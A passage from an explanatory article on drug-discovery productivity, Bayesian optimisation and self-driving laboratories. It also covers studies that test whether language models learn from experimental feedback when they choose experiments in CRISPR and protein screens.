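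Stricter regulation raises both costs and standards. The United States tightened its rules in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster, and later scandals led to more requirements, which regulators rarely relaxed. Scannell told Lubroth that he would now call this a change in social expectations, since few people would want researchers to treat patients as they did in 1950.

Regulation may also have reduced predictive validity. Singh and Scannell write in Drug Target Review that researchers between the 1950s and 1970s could move quickly from the laboratory to human trials, and that "people are a pretty good model of people". Researchers discovered every major class of antidepressant by giving compounds to people and observing the effects. Once the rules required more work before human trials, companies had to rely more on animals and cells. This change involved both stricter regulation and weaker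 tests, so it would be a mistake to count them as two separate causes or to treat either as the whole explanation.

Scannell treats predictive validity as only part of the explanation. In the interview with Lubroth, he said that the four causes he proposed in 2012 were still broadly right for the period up to 2010: competition from old drugs, cautious regulators, a habit of solving problems by spending more, and too much faith in molecular biology and mass screening. His later work on predictive validity mainly develops the last of these.

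His theory also has a problem similar to the one he finds in the low-hanging fruit argument. Nobody measured the average validity of drug tests in 1950 or in 2010, so the claim that it fell rests largely on the decline it is supposed to explain. Measuring it is difficult because candidates that fail early tests are almost never tried in people, so researchers can't find out how many would have worked. Even distinguishing a correlation of 0.7 from one of 0.5 would take hundreds of drugs with known results. Scannell and colleagues compare predictive validity to dark matter, which explains a range of observations but largely can't be measured directly.

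The best evidence comes from cases where new drugs followed a new test. Researchers isolated the hepatitis C virus in 1989 but could hardly grow it in cells, and tests on its isolated proteins were a poor guide to what would work in patients. About ten years later, a team created replicons, shortened versions of the virus's genetic material that copy themselves inside cells. Researchers could add a gene that makes the cells glow while the copying continues, which made it practical to screen large numbers of compounds. Replicons were critical for discovering most of the first classes of drugs that attack the virus directly, and for developing all of them. These drugs cure the infection quickly and replaced a treatment that many patients could barely tolerate.

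The replicon is less realistic than the whole virus, since it lacks the genes for the virus's outer structure, but it captured enough of the biology to identify useful drugs. This better test made high-throughput screening practical and productive. But the improvement was much larger than 0.1, because researchers went from having almost no usable test to having a good one. Hepatitis C is therefore better evidence that valid tests matter in general than that small differences between them matter so much.

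## Choosing experiments by algorithm

Once a laboratory has a test it trusts, it still has to decide what to test first. Chemists usually rely on experience. In active learning, an algorithm uses the results so far to choose the next experiment or batch of experiments. A self-driving laboratory combines such an algorithm with robots that carry out the chosen experiments, so nobody has to step in between rounds.

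### What a test is worth before anyone runs it

To choose well, an algorithm has to put a value on each experiment before its result is known. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed valuing an experiment by how much it should reduce uncertainty on average, with uncertainty measured as Shannon entropy, in bits. If 1,000 doses are equally likely to be the lowest one that works, the entropy is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so ten yes-or-no questions are enough to find it.

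The modern name for Lindley's measure is expected information gain. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, define it in a form equivalent to this:

EIG(ξ) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y, ξ)]

Here θ is what the laboratory wants to know, ξ is the experiment it is considering, and y is the result. H(θ) is the current uncertainty about θ. The second term is the uncertainty that will remain, averaged over the experiment's possible results. To calculate it, the laboratory needs a prior (how likely each value of θ is now) and a model of how likely each result is for each value of θ.

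The same quantity equals the uncertainty about the result minus the part that comes from noise, a form that is easier to work out by hand. In the dose problem, a test at 500 is equally likely to work or not, so it gives 1 bit. A test at 100 has only a 10% chance of working, so it gives 0.47 bits on average. Testing 100, 200 and so on up to 900 in one round has ten equally likely outcomes and gives 3.3 bits, so three such rounds were enough. If each test is wrong one time in ten, the test at 500 gives only 0.53 bits on average, and removing all ten bits of uncertainty takes at least 19 tests on average instead of ten.

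Rainforth and colleagues call this the most commonly used measure for choosing experiments and typically the best-performing one. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) still starts from it. But it takes a lot of computing. For most real problems, a computer has to simulate many possible results, then run more simulations for each one to estimate how likely it was. With the basic method, halving the error takes about eight times as much computing, compared with four times for an ordinary simulated average. Rainforth and colleagues think the amount of computing needed has been the main barrier to using the measure, though newer techniques reduce it.

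Even with faster computing, the method still depends on a model of the experiment. If that model is poor, the calculated gains will be wrong, and Rainforth and colleagues accept that simpler rules of thumb can then work better.

### Gaining information and finding a good candidate

*Optimal experimental design* (2024) says that Lindley did not originally base his reasoning on decision theory, and that Bernardo justified it that way in 1979. According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, Lindley's approach is for cases where the purpose is "simply to gain knowledge about a phenomenon". Many laboratories, however, want to find a good candidate more than they want to learn about all the candidates.

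Suppose a chemist wants to maximize a reaction's yield, the percentage of the starting material that becomes product. The best recipe so far gives 70%. A surrogate model predicts the yields of four untested recipes, with a standard deviation for each prediction. The table shows what testing each recipe would be worth.

| Recipe | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Information gain (bits) | Expected improvement (points of yield) |
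|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 5 | 0.96 | 3.15 |
| B | 65% | 15 | 2.35 | 3.81 |
| C | 30% | 20 | 2.75 | 0.17 |
| D | 60% | 15 | 2.35 | 2.27 |

The information column shows how much the chemist would learn about each recipe's own yield by testing it, if readings had a standard error of 3 points. C is the best choice on this measure because its yield is the most uncertain. But C has only a 2% chance of beating the current recipe, so the chemist would probably learn only how much worse it is.

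Expected improvement is the average amount by which a test would beat the best result so far, counting any result that fails to beat it as zero. When the prediction follows a bell curve, the formula is

EI = (μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), with z = (μ − b)/σ

where μ is the predicted yield, σ its standard deviation and b the best yield so far. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and φ(z) is the curve's height there. In its usual form, the calculation treats readings as exact.

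A chemist who went by the predictions alone would test A. However, expected improvement is higher for B, which will probably do worse than the current recipe but has a fair chance of doing much better. If B does worse, the chemist has lost only one test.

Information gain can also help find a good candidate if θ is which recipe is best, instead of the yield of each one. This approach is called entropy search. Testing C then loses most of its value, because C's yield hardly affects which recipe is best. *Efficient computation of the Knowledge Gradient for Bayesian Optimization* (2022) describes entropy search and the knowledge gradient, which favours the test expected to raise the model's highest prediction the most.

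### One cycle of Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is the most common form of active learning in self-driving laboratories. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) traces it to work by Kushner in 1964 and by Žilinskas and Močkus in the 1970s. The method usually works best when researchers are adjusting no more than about 20 quantities, such as temperature and concentration, and can run at most a few hundred tests.

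The laboratory begins by testing a few recipes spread across the range of possibilities, often chosen at random. It then fits the surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, which predicts a bell curve of possible yields for each untested recipe. A Gaussian process assumes that the more alike two recipes are, the more strongly their yields are correlated, so measuring one yield also changes the prediction for the other.

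Next, the algorithm calculates the expected improvement of every candidate, and the laboratory tests the one with the highest value, which is B in the example. Suppose B gives 80%, which is 15 points above its prediction. If B and D differ only in their solvent and have a correlation of 0.8, the update raises D's predicted yield by 0.8 × 15 = 12 points, to 72%, and reduces its standard deviation from 15 to 9. D's expected improvement over the new best of 80% is 0.92, while A's has fallen to 0.12 if A is unrelated to B. The laboratory therefore tests D next.

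If B had given only 50%, D's prediction would have dropped to 48% and its expected improvement to 0.02, so the laboratory would have tested A instead. In either case, the laboratory learns about two recipes from one test. The method does better than random testing because it saves tests in this way.

The cycle repeats until the budget runs out. The laboratory then reports either the best recipe it has tested or the one with the highest predicted performance, as *Information-theoretic Bayesian Optimization* (2025) explains.

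### Measuring how much an algorithm helps

Researchers measure the benefit by comparing the algorithm with a reference strategy, most often random sampling. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments the reference strategy needs to reach a target, divided by the number the algorithm needs. The enhancement factor is the algorithm's best result after a given number of experiments, divided by the reference strategy's best result after the same number.

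Suppose a researcher tests candidates at random, looking for any in the top 1%. The chance that n tests all miss is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below one half at n = 69. An algorithm with an acceleration factor of 6 would reach an even chance of success in about 12 tests instead of 69. This saves much more time if each test takes a week than if a robot can run all 69 overnight.

The enhancement factor for the same comparison changes with the number of tests. After 12 tests, random selection has an 11% chance of success, and the algorithm's chance is 4.4 times as high. After 300 tests, random selection has a 95% chance, so even a perfect algorithm could improve on it by only about 5%.

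The enhancement factor also has a ceiling when researchers calculate it from the property itself, such as a material's strength. If the best material is only twice as strong as the median one, the factor cannot exceed 2 on average. A small enhancement factor may therefore reflect similar candidates rather than a poor algorithm. Adding a constant to every reading would change the enhancement factor but not the acceleration factor.

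### Results from self-driving laboratories

*Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published comparisons, covering 42 studies with 63 benchmarks on problems such as catalysts, solar-cell films, nanoparticles and printed structures. Almost all the studies used Bayesian optimisation. The acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

The factors tended to be larger in problems with more dimensions, meaning more quantities to adjust. This makes sense because random sampling gets much worse as dimensions are added. Suppose good results require every quantity to fall within a particular 30% of its range. With two quantities, 9% of all combinations are good, and eight random tests give an even chance of finding one. With six, 0.07% are good, and the same chance takes about 950 tests. An algorithm that learns which adjustments improve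 the result avoids much of this increase in tests.

The trend is loose, though. The largest factor in the review, 100, comes from a four-dimensional problem, while the two ten-dimensional problems have factors of 8 and 15. The studies also differ in their targets and reference strategies, not only in dimension.

Enhancement typically peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per dimension, or 60 to 120 for a problem with six dimensions, and then declined as random sampling caught up. The peak values varied widely, partly because researchers used the term for two measures. Those who compared the best property value each strategy had found reported factors between 1 and 2, while those who counted high-performing candidates reported much larger factors, up to 23.

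Adesiji and colleagues also simulated searches for a single peak on a two-dimensional map. The algorithm needed more experiments to find steeper peaks, but its advantage over random sampling was also greater for them.

### The same data with different goals

The acceleration factor depends heavily on what the laboratory is trying to achieve. *Benchmarking the acceleration of materials discovery by sequential learning* (Rohr, Stein and colleagues, 2020) showed this with catalysts for producing oxygen from water. The researchers used four sets of 2,121 metal-oxide catalysts, each set made from six metals in different proportions. Earlier experiments had measured every catalyst, so the researchers could replay the search many times and see how quickly different algorithms found the top 1%.

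In the first set, random sampling needed 69 tests for an even chance of finding one top catalyst. The best algorithm needed about 23, making it three times as fast, and the other two were less than twice as fast as random sampling. An algorithm needs some results before its predictions are useful, and by then random sampling may already have found a good catalyst.

The gain was much larger when the goal was to find most of the top catalysts. Two of the algorithms typically found 80% of them in about 100 tests. Random sampling would need to test 1,697 catalysts, about 80% of the whole set, so the two algorithms were about 17 times faster. In some settings they were up to 20 times faster, the figure the study is best known for.

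A poorly chosen algorithm can need more tests than random sampling. Rohr and colleagues found some acceleration factors below 0.05, which means needing more than 20 times as many. One cause was a setting that always picked the catalyst whose performance was most uncertain, which slowed the discovery of good ones.

When the goal was instead a model that could predict every catalyst's performance, algorithms that favored promising candidates produced worse models than random sampling, regardless of the number of tests, because they collected too little data on poor catalysts. Picking the catalysts whose performance was most uncertain did somewhat better than random sampling, but only after 300 to more than 1,000 tests, depending on the set of catalysts. A laboratory that chooses experiments to find one good candidate may therefore have poor data for building a predictive model.

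### How reliable the median is

The median of 6 comes only from laboratories that reported a comparison. Adesiji and colleagues examined 111 papers on self-driving laboratories and found that only 40% reported any attempt to benchmark performance. If researchers are more likely to publish a comparison that makes their system look good, the typical gain is smaller than this median.

Most of the comparisons also replay old data. Of the 33 acceleration factors in the review's table, 19 come from retrospective tests, in which the algorithm searches existing results, and seven come from computer models. Replays need no new experiments, so researchers can repeat them many times, but the algorithm can only choose candidates that somebody has already tested. The factor of 100 comes from a simulation built from experimental data on metal films, in which 100 guided steps matched 10,000 random ones.

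The remaining seven factors are classed as experimental, but few of them compare an algorithm with random sampling in new experiments. Apart from one grid comparison, the largest is 37.5, for a laboratory making quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals. Researchers first ran 150 experiments spread evenly across the possible conditions. The algorithm then beat the best of them within four more experiments, which gives a factor of 150/4, or 37.5. However, the algorithm had learned from those 150 experiments. Counting them gives 154 experiments for the algorithm against 150 for the reference, which is no acceleration.

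Two more of the factors, 18 and 56, come from one study of printed structures. For both, the study compared the same optimiser with a grid of 600 designs, each tested three times, but used different targets. When other researchers replayed toughness data and used random sampling as the reference, they found factors of only 2 to 8. A grid can be a weak reference because, as Rohr and colleagues point out, making its steps finer than necessary adds experiments without adding much information. The same algorithm then looks better by comparison.

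Another of the seven factors compares an optimiser that started with information from a simulation with one that started without it. The simulation reduced the number of experiments tenfold. This result is useful, but it measures the value of the simulation, since both optimisers chose their experiments by algorithm. Another factor, of 20, comes from a study that the review elsewhere describes as using Rohr and colleagues' existing catalyst data.

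The remaining two comparisons are both from 2025. Wu and colleagues used an algorithm to make gold nanoparticles with four branches, and compared the algorithm with random search over 30 experiments. They set four goals for how the particles absorb light, to be met in order. Random search sometimes met the first three but never the fourth, and the review gives an acceleration factor of 10. Cakan and colleagues looked for solar-cell films that would withstand light and heat, and needed 2.5 times fewer experiments than a grid search.

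Other experiments with a control measured the quality of the results rather than the speed of the search. In 2022, Liu and colleagues tested 85 sets of conditions for making solar-cell films and found four times as many high-performing films with Bayesian optimisation as with evenly spread sampling. In 2024, Bai and colleagues found a catalyst 2.3 times as active as the best from random sampling. These studies are good evidence that algorithms can improve real searches, but they are too few to establish a typical acceleration factor.

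Another problem is that, as Adesiji and colleagues note, benchmarks often leave out the experiments used to develop the laboratory or to decide which range of conditions to search. Suppose random sampling needs 60 tests and an algorithm needs ten, a factor of 6. If both first require 30 tests to find a sensible range, the totals are 90 and 40, and the factor falls to 2.25. This set-up work would matter less in a longer campaign, or if several campaigns shared it.

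Finally, few laboratories choose experiments at random. If a chemist reaches a target three times as fast as random sampling and an algorithm reaches it six times as fast, the algorithm is only twice as fast as the chemist. Comparisons with people are therefore more useful for estimating how much a laboratory would gain.

### Algorithms against chemists

*Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis* (Shields, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) describes the most extensive comparison with experts, an online game based on a palladium-catalysed reaction used to make an experimental drug. Players chose a base, a solvent, a temperature, a concentration and a ligand, which is a molecule that attaches to the palladium and changes how it behaves. The researchers had already run all 1,728 combinations in the laboratory, so each choice returned a measured yield.

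Fifty chemists and engineers from universities and the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb took part. Each could run up to 20 batches of five experiments and use their own knowledge, but could not look anything up. The researchers ran the optimiser 50 times under the same limits, starting each run with five random experiments.

According to Adesiji and colleagues, the chemists' yields were 15% higher in the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the optimiser was ahead on average. Every optimiser run eventually reached the best yield. Of the 50 players, 28 came within 1% of it and 32 within 5%. All three of the best recipes used the same unconventional ligand. A random search of 100 experiments would have had only about a 16% chance of finding one of those recipes, so both the chemists and the optimiser did much better than random sampling.

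Many players stopped early because they thought they had already found the best conditions, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Shields and colleagues therefore analysed the results under two extreme assumptions. If players who stopped would never have improved, the optimiser's lead was statistically significant after the fifth batch, or 25 experiments. If they would have reached a 100% yield in their next batch, the chemists and the optimiser did not differ significantly. The second assumption is unrealistically generous to the chemists, but it shows that part of the optimiser's advantage may have come from continuing to experiment after finding good conditions. Chemists who did the same could gain some of that advantage without an algorithm.

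The researchers also gave the optimiser the chemists' first choices instead of random ones. It started with better yields, but its later progress was largely unchanged, so in this problem expert knowledge contributed little once the algorithm had enough results.

However, people had already decided which 1,728 combinations were worth considering, and the researchers had tuned the optimiser's settings on six earlier palladium reactions. Shields told the Princeton Department of Chemistry that the software lets chemists add what they know about a reaction, and that there will always be cases where human expertise is valuable.

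A referee raised a related objection in the *Peer Review File* (2021), arguing that the search spaces were small and that running every reaction beforehand defeated the purpose of active learning, since real chemists face millions of possible combinations. This is a fair criticism of the game as a model of ordinary laboratory work, but the game doesn't necessarily exaggerate the algorithm's advantage, because a larger space could be harder for people too.

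The review's table has one other comparison of an algorithm with people, and it is much smaller. Nakayama and colleagues simulated the search for the best temperature at which to make a material. Experts needed 13 or 14 trials, while Bayesian optimisation with well-chosen settings needed ten, an acceleration factor of 1.3. People can picture the whole problem when there is only one quantity to adjust, so this result probably underestimates the gain in more complicated searches. Still, neither study is evidence that algorithms are typically six times faster than experts.

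### When choosing carefully gains little

Choosing experiments by algorithm helps little in a search through many unrelated compounds. If exactly one of 1,000 works, testing any of them gives an average of 0.011 bits of information, about a ninetieth of what the first halving test gives in the dose problem. A Gaussian process would still make predictions by assuming that similar compounds behave alike, but those predictions would not help.

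How a laboratory describes its candidates affects how much structure an algorithm can find. Shields and colleagues tried to predict yields for two ligands missing from the original data. Their best model predicted the yields well for one ligand, but every model did poorly for the other, mostly by predicting yields that were too high. The best conditions for that second ligand were still among those with the highest predictions, so such predictions could help a chemist decide what to test next, but they would be a poor substitute for measuring the yields.

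Noise reduces the information each test provides. When recipe B's predicted yield had a standard deviation of 15 points and readings had a standard error of 3, a test provided 2.35 bits. With a standard error of 15, it would provide only 0.5 bits. Noise can also make the algorithm misidentify the best candidate. If 100 recipes are equally good and each reading has a standard error of 5 points, the highest reading will on average be 12.5 points too high. An algorithm that treats this reading as exact will then compare other recipes with an inflated yield.

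In the simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, noise greatly increased the number of experiments needed to reach peak enhancement when the peak was steep. Better measurements are therefore especially valuable in the complicated problems where algorithms seem most attractive. The results may not carry over to screens on living cells, where the noise and the relationships between candidates can be different. Of the review's acceleration factors, the closest to medicine comes from a set of old measurements of drug solubility.

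Experiments can also provide more information when the algorithm uses each result to choose the next one. In the dose problem, nine tests in one batch provide 3.3 bits of information, while nine in sequence provide about 9. Shields and colleagues compromised with batches of five. Their software chose each later experiment in a batch by assuming that the earlier ones had given their predicted results, which helped to avoid picking five nearly identical recipes.

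Running far fewer tests may not save much time if testing is only part of the work. Rohr and colleagues printed and heated their catalysts together, so choosing them one at a time would have shortened only the measurements that followed. Suppose making the candidates takes half of a project's time and testing them takes half. Running a sixth as many tests would make the whole project only 1.7 times faster, and running a twentieth as many would make it 1.9 times faster.

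## Language models as choosers of experiments

An optimiser usually begins with a few random tests, because its only information about the candidates comes from measurements. A large language model is trained on vast amounts of text, which may include information about many of the candidates. Given a description of the experiment, the model can suggest promising ones before the laboratory has tested anything. Researchers test these, add the results to the model's instructions, known as the prompt, and ask for the next batch.

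Much of the evidence comes from CRISPR screens. CRISPR lets biologists switch off a chosen gene or change its activity, and a screen measures how cells respond when thousands of genes are changed this way, one at a time. A gene is a hit if changing it produces the response the biologists are looking for. *BioDiscoveryAgent* (2024), which introduced a language-model agent that designs such experiments, puts a typical screen at around 19,000 genes. From a handful to a few thousand of them may be hits.

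### First guesses and revisions

A language model can find hits by making good first guesses from what it has read, or by revising its guesses well once results arrive. Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, describe a model that received no results. It had to find genes that, when switched off, change the brightness of a stain in the cell's nucleus. Of 7,975 genes, 152 do this, so 100 genes chosen at random would include about two hits. The model's first 100 choices contained five hits. They included genes for packing DNA, dividing cells and repairing damage, and without results to learn from, the model kept choosing from the same few categories. After 1,000 tests it had found 28 hits, compared with about 19 expected from random choice.

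If a model's whole advantage comes from what it has read, the laboratory can ask it for 1,000 genes at once and test them in a single batch. Testing in several rounds helps only if the model uses the results of one round to choose genes for the next.

A good first guess may also be recalled from a published answer, which would not help with a new problem. *What Are LLM Agents Actually Learning on Low-Budget Molecular Optimization Benchmarks?* (2026) found that submitting known reference molecules was enough to achieve most of the score of one agent limited to 50 tests. When clues to the molecules' identity were removed, an agent still beat REINVENT, an established molecule-design program, on two tasks. Some of the success therefore came from searching, but much less than the original scores suggested.

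### The shuffled-feedback test

Researchers can test whether a model uses its experimental results by giving it false ones. Suppose the model has chosen 100 genes to test and five were hits. Before adding the results to the prompt, the researchers move the five "hit" labels to genes picked at random from the same 100. The prompt has the same gene names, number of hits and length, but on average only one true hit in 20 keeps its label.

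Shuffling the results shows whether the model's performance depends on information about which genes were hits. If it does, the model will do worse with the shuffled results.

The drop in performance when results are shuffled combines the benefit of true results with the harm done by false ones, because a model that relies on false results will choose worse experiments than it would with no results. Comparing true results with hidden results measures the benefit alone. The best design therefore tests the model with true results, shuffled results and no results.

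### Two studies with opposite findings

In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) ran the shuffled-feedback test on BioDiscoveryAgent. They used five finished screens, each covering more than 18,000 genes, and looked up the result for every gene the agent chose. The agent chose 128 genes in each of five rounds. The table shows the average number of hits across the five screens.

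| Model | True results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |

Shuffling made no difference to any of the three models. Random choice averaged 30.3 hits, so Claude's first guesses were valuable, while Qwen did no better than chance. Gupta and colleagues conclude that current language models do not design experiments from feedback. That conclusion is broad for a test of three models, two of which were small and barely useful for this task.

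They also compared the agents built on the two small models with a Gaussian process and with linear UCB, which fits a simple linear model to the results and picks the genes with the highest predictions after adding an allowance for uncertainty. Both methods worked from numerical descriptions of the genes taken from the same language models, so they could outperform the agents only by using the results better. Linear UCB found more hits than the agent in eight of ten comparisons. The Gaussian process was much less reliable, doing very well on one screen but worse than random choice on the other four.

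Gupta and colleagues then divided the work between a language model and a simple program. In each round, the model picked five genes to search around, and the program filled the batch with the genes most similar to them. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the best version averaged 90.7 hits. When the researchers replaced the model's five genes with random ones, the average fell to 48.1, so the model was good at choosing where to search. An agent that used the same model to choose every gene averaged only 58.6, so the simple program was better at filling the batch.

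Wainrib and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about feedback. They used data from Cell Painting, in which biologists stain several parts of a cell and software measures thousands of features of its appearance. The existing dataset records how these features changed when researchers switched off each of about 8,000 genes. For each of ten features, an agent searched for the genes that affected it, choosing 100 genes in each of ten rounds. Wainrib and colleagues repeated each search ten times.

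| How the genes were chosen | Average hits in 1,000 tests |
|---|---|
| At random | 11.0 |
| Gaussian process using known protein interactions | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no results | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, shuffled results | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, true results | 29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, true results, more detail on each cell's appearance and a running list of hypotheses | 31.4 |

Showing the model the true results of its earlier experiments raised the number of hits by 44%, and shuffling those results removed the whole gain. The model's prior knowledge yielded about nine more hits than random choice, and feedback from the experiments added another nine.

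Most of the gain came from groups of related genes. After finding one hit in a protein complex, the model would test the genes for the rest of the complex. True results raised the average from 17.0 hits to 43.1 for one feature, but only from 12.8 to 14.3 for another. Shuffled results cut the second feature's average to 7.6, because the model tested genes related to ones that had never been hits.

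### Why the studies disagree

The most obvious difference is the model. When Wainrib and colleagues used the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, true results added only 1.7 hits, which could easily be chance. About 45% of the genes it proposed were missing from the list of available genes, compared with 9% for Sonnet 4.6, and the software replaced missing genes with random ones. The missing genes were real ones from the right families, so Sonnet 4.5 may have drawn sensible conclusions that it couldn't act on. Missing genes are less likely to explain what Gupta and colleagues found, since their screens covered nearly every gene a model could name.

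The tasks also differed in length, with ten rounds giving an agent nine chances to revise its choices and five rounds giving it four. In the Cell Painting study, the gap between the agents with and without results widened over the campaign. Wainrib and colleagues also suggest that their data contain unusually strong patterns among related genes. But Gupta and colleagues' screens contained patterns too. In another of their comparisons, linear UCB averaged 84.2 hits on those screens, nearly three times as many as random choice.

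The prompts may matter as much as either. In Wainrib and colleagues' study, the software took the first few letters of every hit's name, counted which beginnings were most common and added the top five to the prompt. Related genes often have similar names, such as CHD1, CHD2 and CHD4, and the model's instructions were to favour names like those of earlier hits. A few lines of ordinary code therefore did some of the interpretation. The shuffled-feedback test shows that the agent used its results, but not how much the language model contributed. A program that simply tested genes with names like those of earlier hits would have been a useful extra control.

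*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) compared more models by hiding results instead of shuffling them. On 20 finished CRISPR screens, all five models tested this way did better when they could see which genes had been hits, but only by 8% to 14%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, found 4.38 times as many hits as random choice when results were hidden and 4.71 times as many when they were shown. The instructions to use only their knowledge of biology and to return a list of genes without reasoning may have discouraged the models from revising their choices.

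Newer models do use experimental results, so the claim that language models ignore them is out of date. But the benefit of using them ranged from 8% to 44%, depending on the model, task and prompt. In Edwards and colleagues' screens, most of the advantage over random choice still came from the models' first guesses.

Small studies can easily miss an effect of this size. *FGSS-BO* (2026) describes a system in which a language model maintains hypotheses to guide Bayesian optimisation. Its developers shuffled the results used for the hypotheses but let the optimiser keep the true ones. Over six pairs of runs, the shuffled version made faster early progress and the normal version finished slightly better, but neither difference was statistically clear. The feedback may be useless to the language model, or it may have a real benefit that six pairs are too few to detect.

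### Testing something new or measuring again

The gene studies treated every recorded result as correct, so the agents had no reason to test a gene twice. In a laboratory, a high reading may come from a good candidate or from chance error in the measurement. Repeating a test can therefore be worthwhile, even though it uses up a test that could have gone to a new candidate.

In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) measured how five language models handle this choice. Every candidate was a string of four letters from a 20-letter alphabet, which gives 160,000 possibilities. One set of true values was artificial, and two came from published measurements of the proteins GB1 and PhoQ. For the proteins, the researchers replaced the names of the amino acids with arbitrary letters, so the models couldn't recall good answers and had to learn from their measurements. Each result still belonged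 to the right candidate, unlike when feedback is shuffled.

Each campaign had 15 rounds of four measurements, or 60 in total, with a typical error of about 7%. Only 7% of candidates worked. If a model chose one that didn't, the software prompted it for a replacement, and after too many failures in a row it lost that measurement. At the end, the model named one candidate, which the researchers scored by its true value on a scale with a maximum of 8.76.

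For comparison, they wrote a simple rule that tests candidates that differ by one letter from the best found so far, and retests the best one a fixed number of times per round.

| | Repeats, artificial data | Final score, artificial data | Repeats, GB1 | Final score, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
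| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

On the artificial data, three of the five language models used between 75% and 94% of their measurements for repeats, and all five did worse than the simple rule. But the gaps are small, and the researchers chose the rule's number of repeats after seeing which number worked best. Without deliberate repeats, the rule scored 7.71, which is within the range of the language models' scores.

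The results for GB1 are more worrying. Its best candidates differ by much more than the measurement error, so repeating a measurement adds little information. Yet DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of only 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tested 3.9.

These models seem to repeat candidates because they fail to generate new ones. Giving them a summary of their earlier readings changed the share of repeats by less than five percentage points. But when a simple program gave them a list of ten untried candidates, their repeats on the artificial data fell by 18 to 31 points. On GB1, such a list raised the final scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three points.

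Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem on the artificial data. In 78% of campaigns it chose a winner it had measured only once. When the researchers replayed these campaigns and used the last four measurements to retest its leading candidates, they recovered about a quarter of what the model had lost by choosing the wrong winner.

GPT-6.1 Sol beat the simple rule on GB1, 6.36 to 6.09. But it named the same candidate in 12 of its 30 campaigns, so those successes were hardly independent. When Karim and Keon allowed for this, the plausible range for its lead just included zero.

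The models also worked under unusual restrictions. They had no tools, so they couldn't write a program to analyse their readings, and the prompt didn't mention measurement error or repeats. Reasoning was off or at its lowest setting, but turning it on reduced repeats only to 69% for Opus 4.7 and 82% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a lack of reasoning doesn't fully explain them. Tools might help more. The list of untried candidates that improved the scores came from a simple model fitted to the agent's own readings, and an agent able to write code could produce a similar list itself.

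### Handing over to a program trained on old screens

If language models are better at first guesses than at revision, a laboratory can use them for the early rounds of experiments and another method afterwards. Edwards and colleagues built a system called AssayLoop on this principle. They collected 1,389 past CRISPR screens and used 1,349 to train a small neural network called AssayFormer, 20 to adjust the system, and 20 later ones for the final test.

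AssayFormer first learned to predict the remaining hits in an old screen after seeing some of the results. It then practised whole campaigns, and its reward in each round was the number of hits it found minus the number found by a version that couldn't see any results. This directly rewarded the use of feedback, unlike a language model's ordinary training.

In AssayLoop, a language model chooses 100 genes in each of the first three rounds, and AssayFormer chooses the genes for the other seven. The table shows the averages for the test screens after about 5% of the genes had been tested.

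| Method | Hits compared with random choice | Share of all hits found |
|---|---|---|
| Genes that were most often hits in old screens | 2.87 times | 14.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 4.71 times | 24.6% |
| AssayFormer alone | 4.83 times | 23.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, then AssayFormer | 5.67 times | 27.7% |

The hand-over works because the two programs draw on different information. The language model can use the description of the screen's purpose to propose relevant genes immediately, but it gains less from each further round. AssayFormer makes little use of the description. When the researchers removed it, the score fell only from 4.83 to 4.52. AssayFormer has learned which genes tend to be hits together. In one test screen, the first 300 genes included 24 hits. AssayFormer's next 100 genes included 11 more hits when it was given those results, and seven when it wasn't.

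A language model may be unable to supply these patterns because they aren't in the literature. Edwards and colleagues tried starting AssayFormer with different numerical descriptions of the genes. It scored 4.83 with descriptions calculated from hits in the old screens, but only 2.60 with descriptions derived from text about the genes. The text-based descriptions were better at recovering known biological relationships but much less useful for finding hits. The old screens also seem far from exhausted as a source of these patterns, since AssayFormer kept improving as the researchers added more of them. Making the network larger did not help.

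The headline figure of 5.67 is relative to random choice, and it leaves out any chosen genes that the old screen never measured. The best language model on its own, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 25.2% of all hits, and the hand-over found 27.7%, which is only about 10% more hits. The test may also overstate how well language models do. It included only screens on which a strong language model could already make somewhat useful predictions. The researchers tested AssayFormer on screens from after its training period, but the papers reporting those screens appeared in 2022 and 2023, so the 2026 language models may have been trained on the results.

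Researchers can also train language models to revise better. Edwards and colleagues trained one with 27 billion parameters on old screens, first with examples from a stronger model and then by rewarding it for finding hits. Its score rose from 2.65 to 3.69. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the game Twenty Questions and rewarded each question by its expected information gain. A separate, larger language model estimated how likely each answer was for each possible object. The trained model asked better questions about categories it had never practised on, and also improved on a test in which a doctor questions a patient. If such training also helps with laboratory work, the hand-over may eventually become unnecessary.

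### Proving the benefit in a real laboratory

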